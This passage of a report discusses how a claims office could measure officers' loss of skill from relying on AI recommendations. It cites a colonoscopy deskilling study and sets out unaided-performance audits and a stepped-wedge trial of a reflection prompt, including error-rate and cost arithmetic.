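A prompt could raise the catch rate while officers slowly lose the ability to judge a claim without help. The office would notice the loss only when the system was down or the software failed in a new way.

Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence on such skill loss. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who performed colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the centres introduced an AI system that points out suspicious growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without the AI.

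A fall of six points is worrying if relying on the AI caused it, but the study can't establish that. The confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and patients weren't randomly assigned. Those examined without AI after its arrival may simply have had fewer adenomas. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts. A prompt for an officer to look for a date helps in a different way from software that draws a box around the growth, so it might preserve skill better, or at least do less damage, but the study doesn't settle that question.

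AI can still be worth using even if people lose some skill. In a separate randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors using such a system found adenomas in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. The loss of skill matters most where people have to work without the system or correct it, and the claims office employs its officers to correct it.

Sánchez proposes regular audits of unaided performance, but acknowledges that nobody has validated them. The claims office can run one with almost no extra work, because officers already do its blind second reviews without the software. If all 20 officers take turns, each does two or three a day. Together they decide 1,000 files a month, enough to detect a rise in their error rate from 10% to 13%. The office has to start the audit before it introduces a prompt, to have a baseline. Officers know when they are doing a second review, so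 the audit measures how well they can work when they are trying.

A second test is whether officers still question recommendations without a prompt. The office could switch all prompts off for one announced day a month and plant errors as usual. It shouldn't remove prompts from single files without warning, because officers may take a missing prompt as a sign that the file is fine. With only a few planted errors per day, the office would need about a year of these monthly tests to learn much.

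### Testing a reflection step in your own office

An office that introduces a prompt everywhere on the same day has no comparison group, so it may credit the prompt with the effects of a software update or the end of the storm season.

A trial with a staggered rollout, called a *stepped-wedge* trial, avoids this problem. Sánchez mentions one in which four stroke centres adopted an alert system at different times. The system led doctors to begin removing clots about 11 minutes sooner.

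The claims office could divide its 20 officers into four teams of five, with a similar mix of claims. No team has the prompt in the first month. At the start of each following month, one more team, chosen at random, gets it, until all four have it in the fifth month. Each month, the office plants ten errors in each team's files and continues the blind reviews. Because a storm or software update affects all the teams, the office can compare teams with and without the prompt in the same month.

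Only the three middle months contain both kinds of team. With 40 planted errors a month, the margin of error on the difference in catch rates would be about 19 points, so the office could miss a useful improvement. Adding the 50 or so real errors that the blind reviews find each month would reduce the margin to about 13 points, and a slower rollout would reduce it further. These margins are somewhat too narrow, because officers on the same team influence each other. Officers may also tell colleagues on other teams what the prompt asks, which would make the prompt look less effective than it is.

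The office should write down beforehand what result would justify keeping the prompt. If the catch rate rises by ten points, officers catch five more errors a day, a gain of 50 at the payoffs given earlier. Each one-point rise in the false rejection rate means they reject 9.5 more good recommendations a day, a loss of 38. A rise of more than about 1.3 points in the false rejection rate would therefore outweigh a ten-point gain in the catch rate, even before counting the officers' time.

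The first team will have used the prompt for four months by the end, so the office can also check whether that team's catch rate falls as officers get used to the question. Ten planted errors a month are enough to reveal only a very large drop, so the office should keep planting them after the rollout. Six months later, it could remove the prompt from two teams chosen at random and see whether their officers still open the plumber's report.
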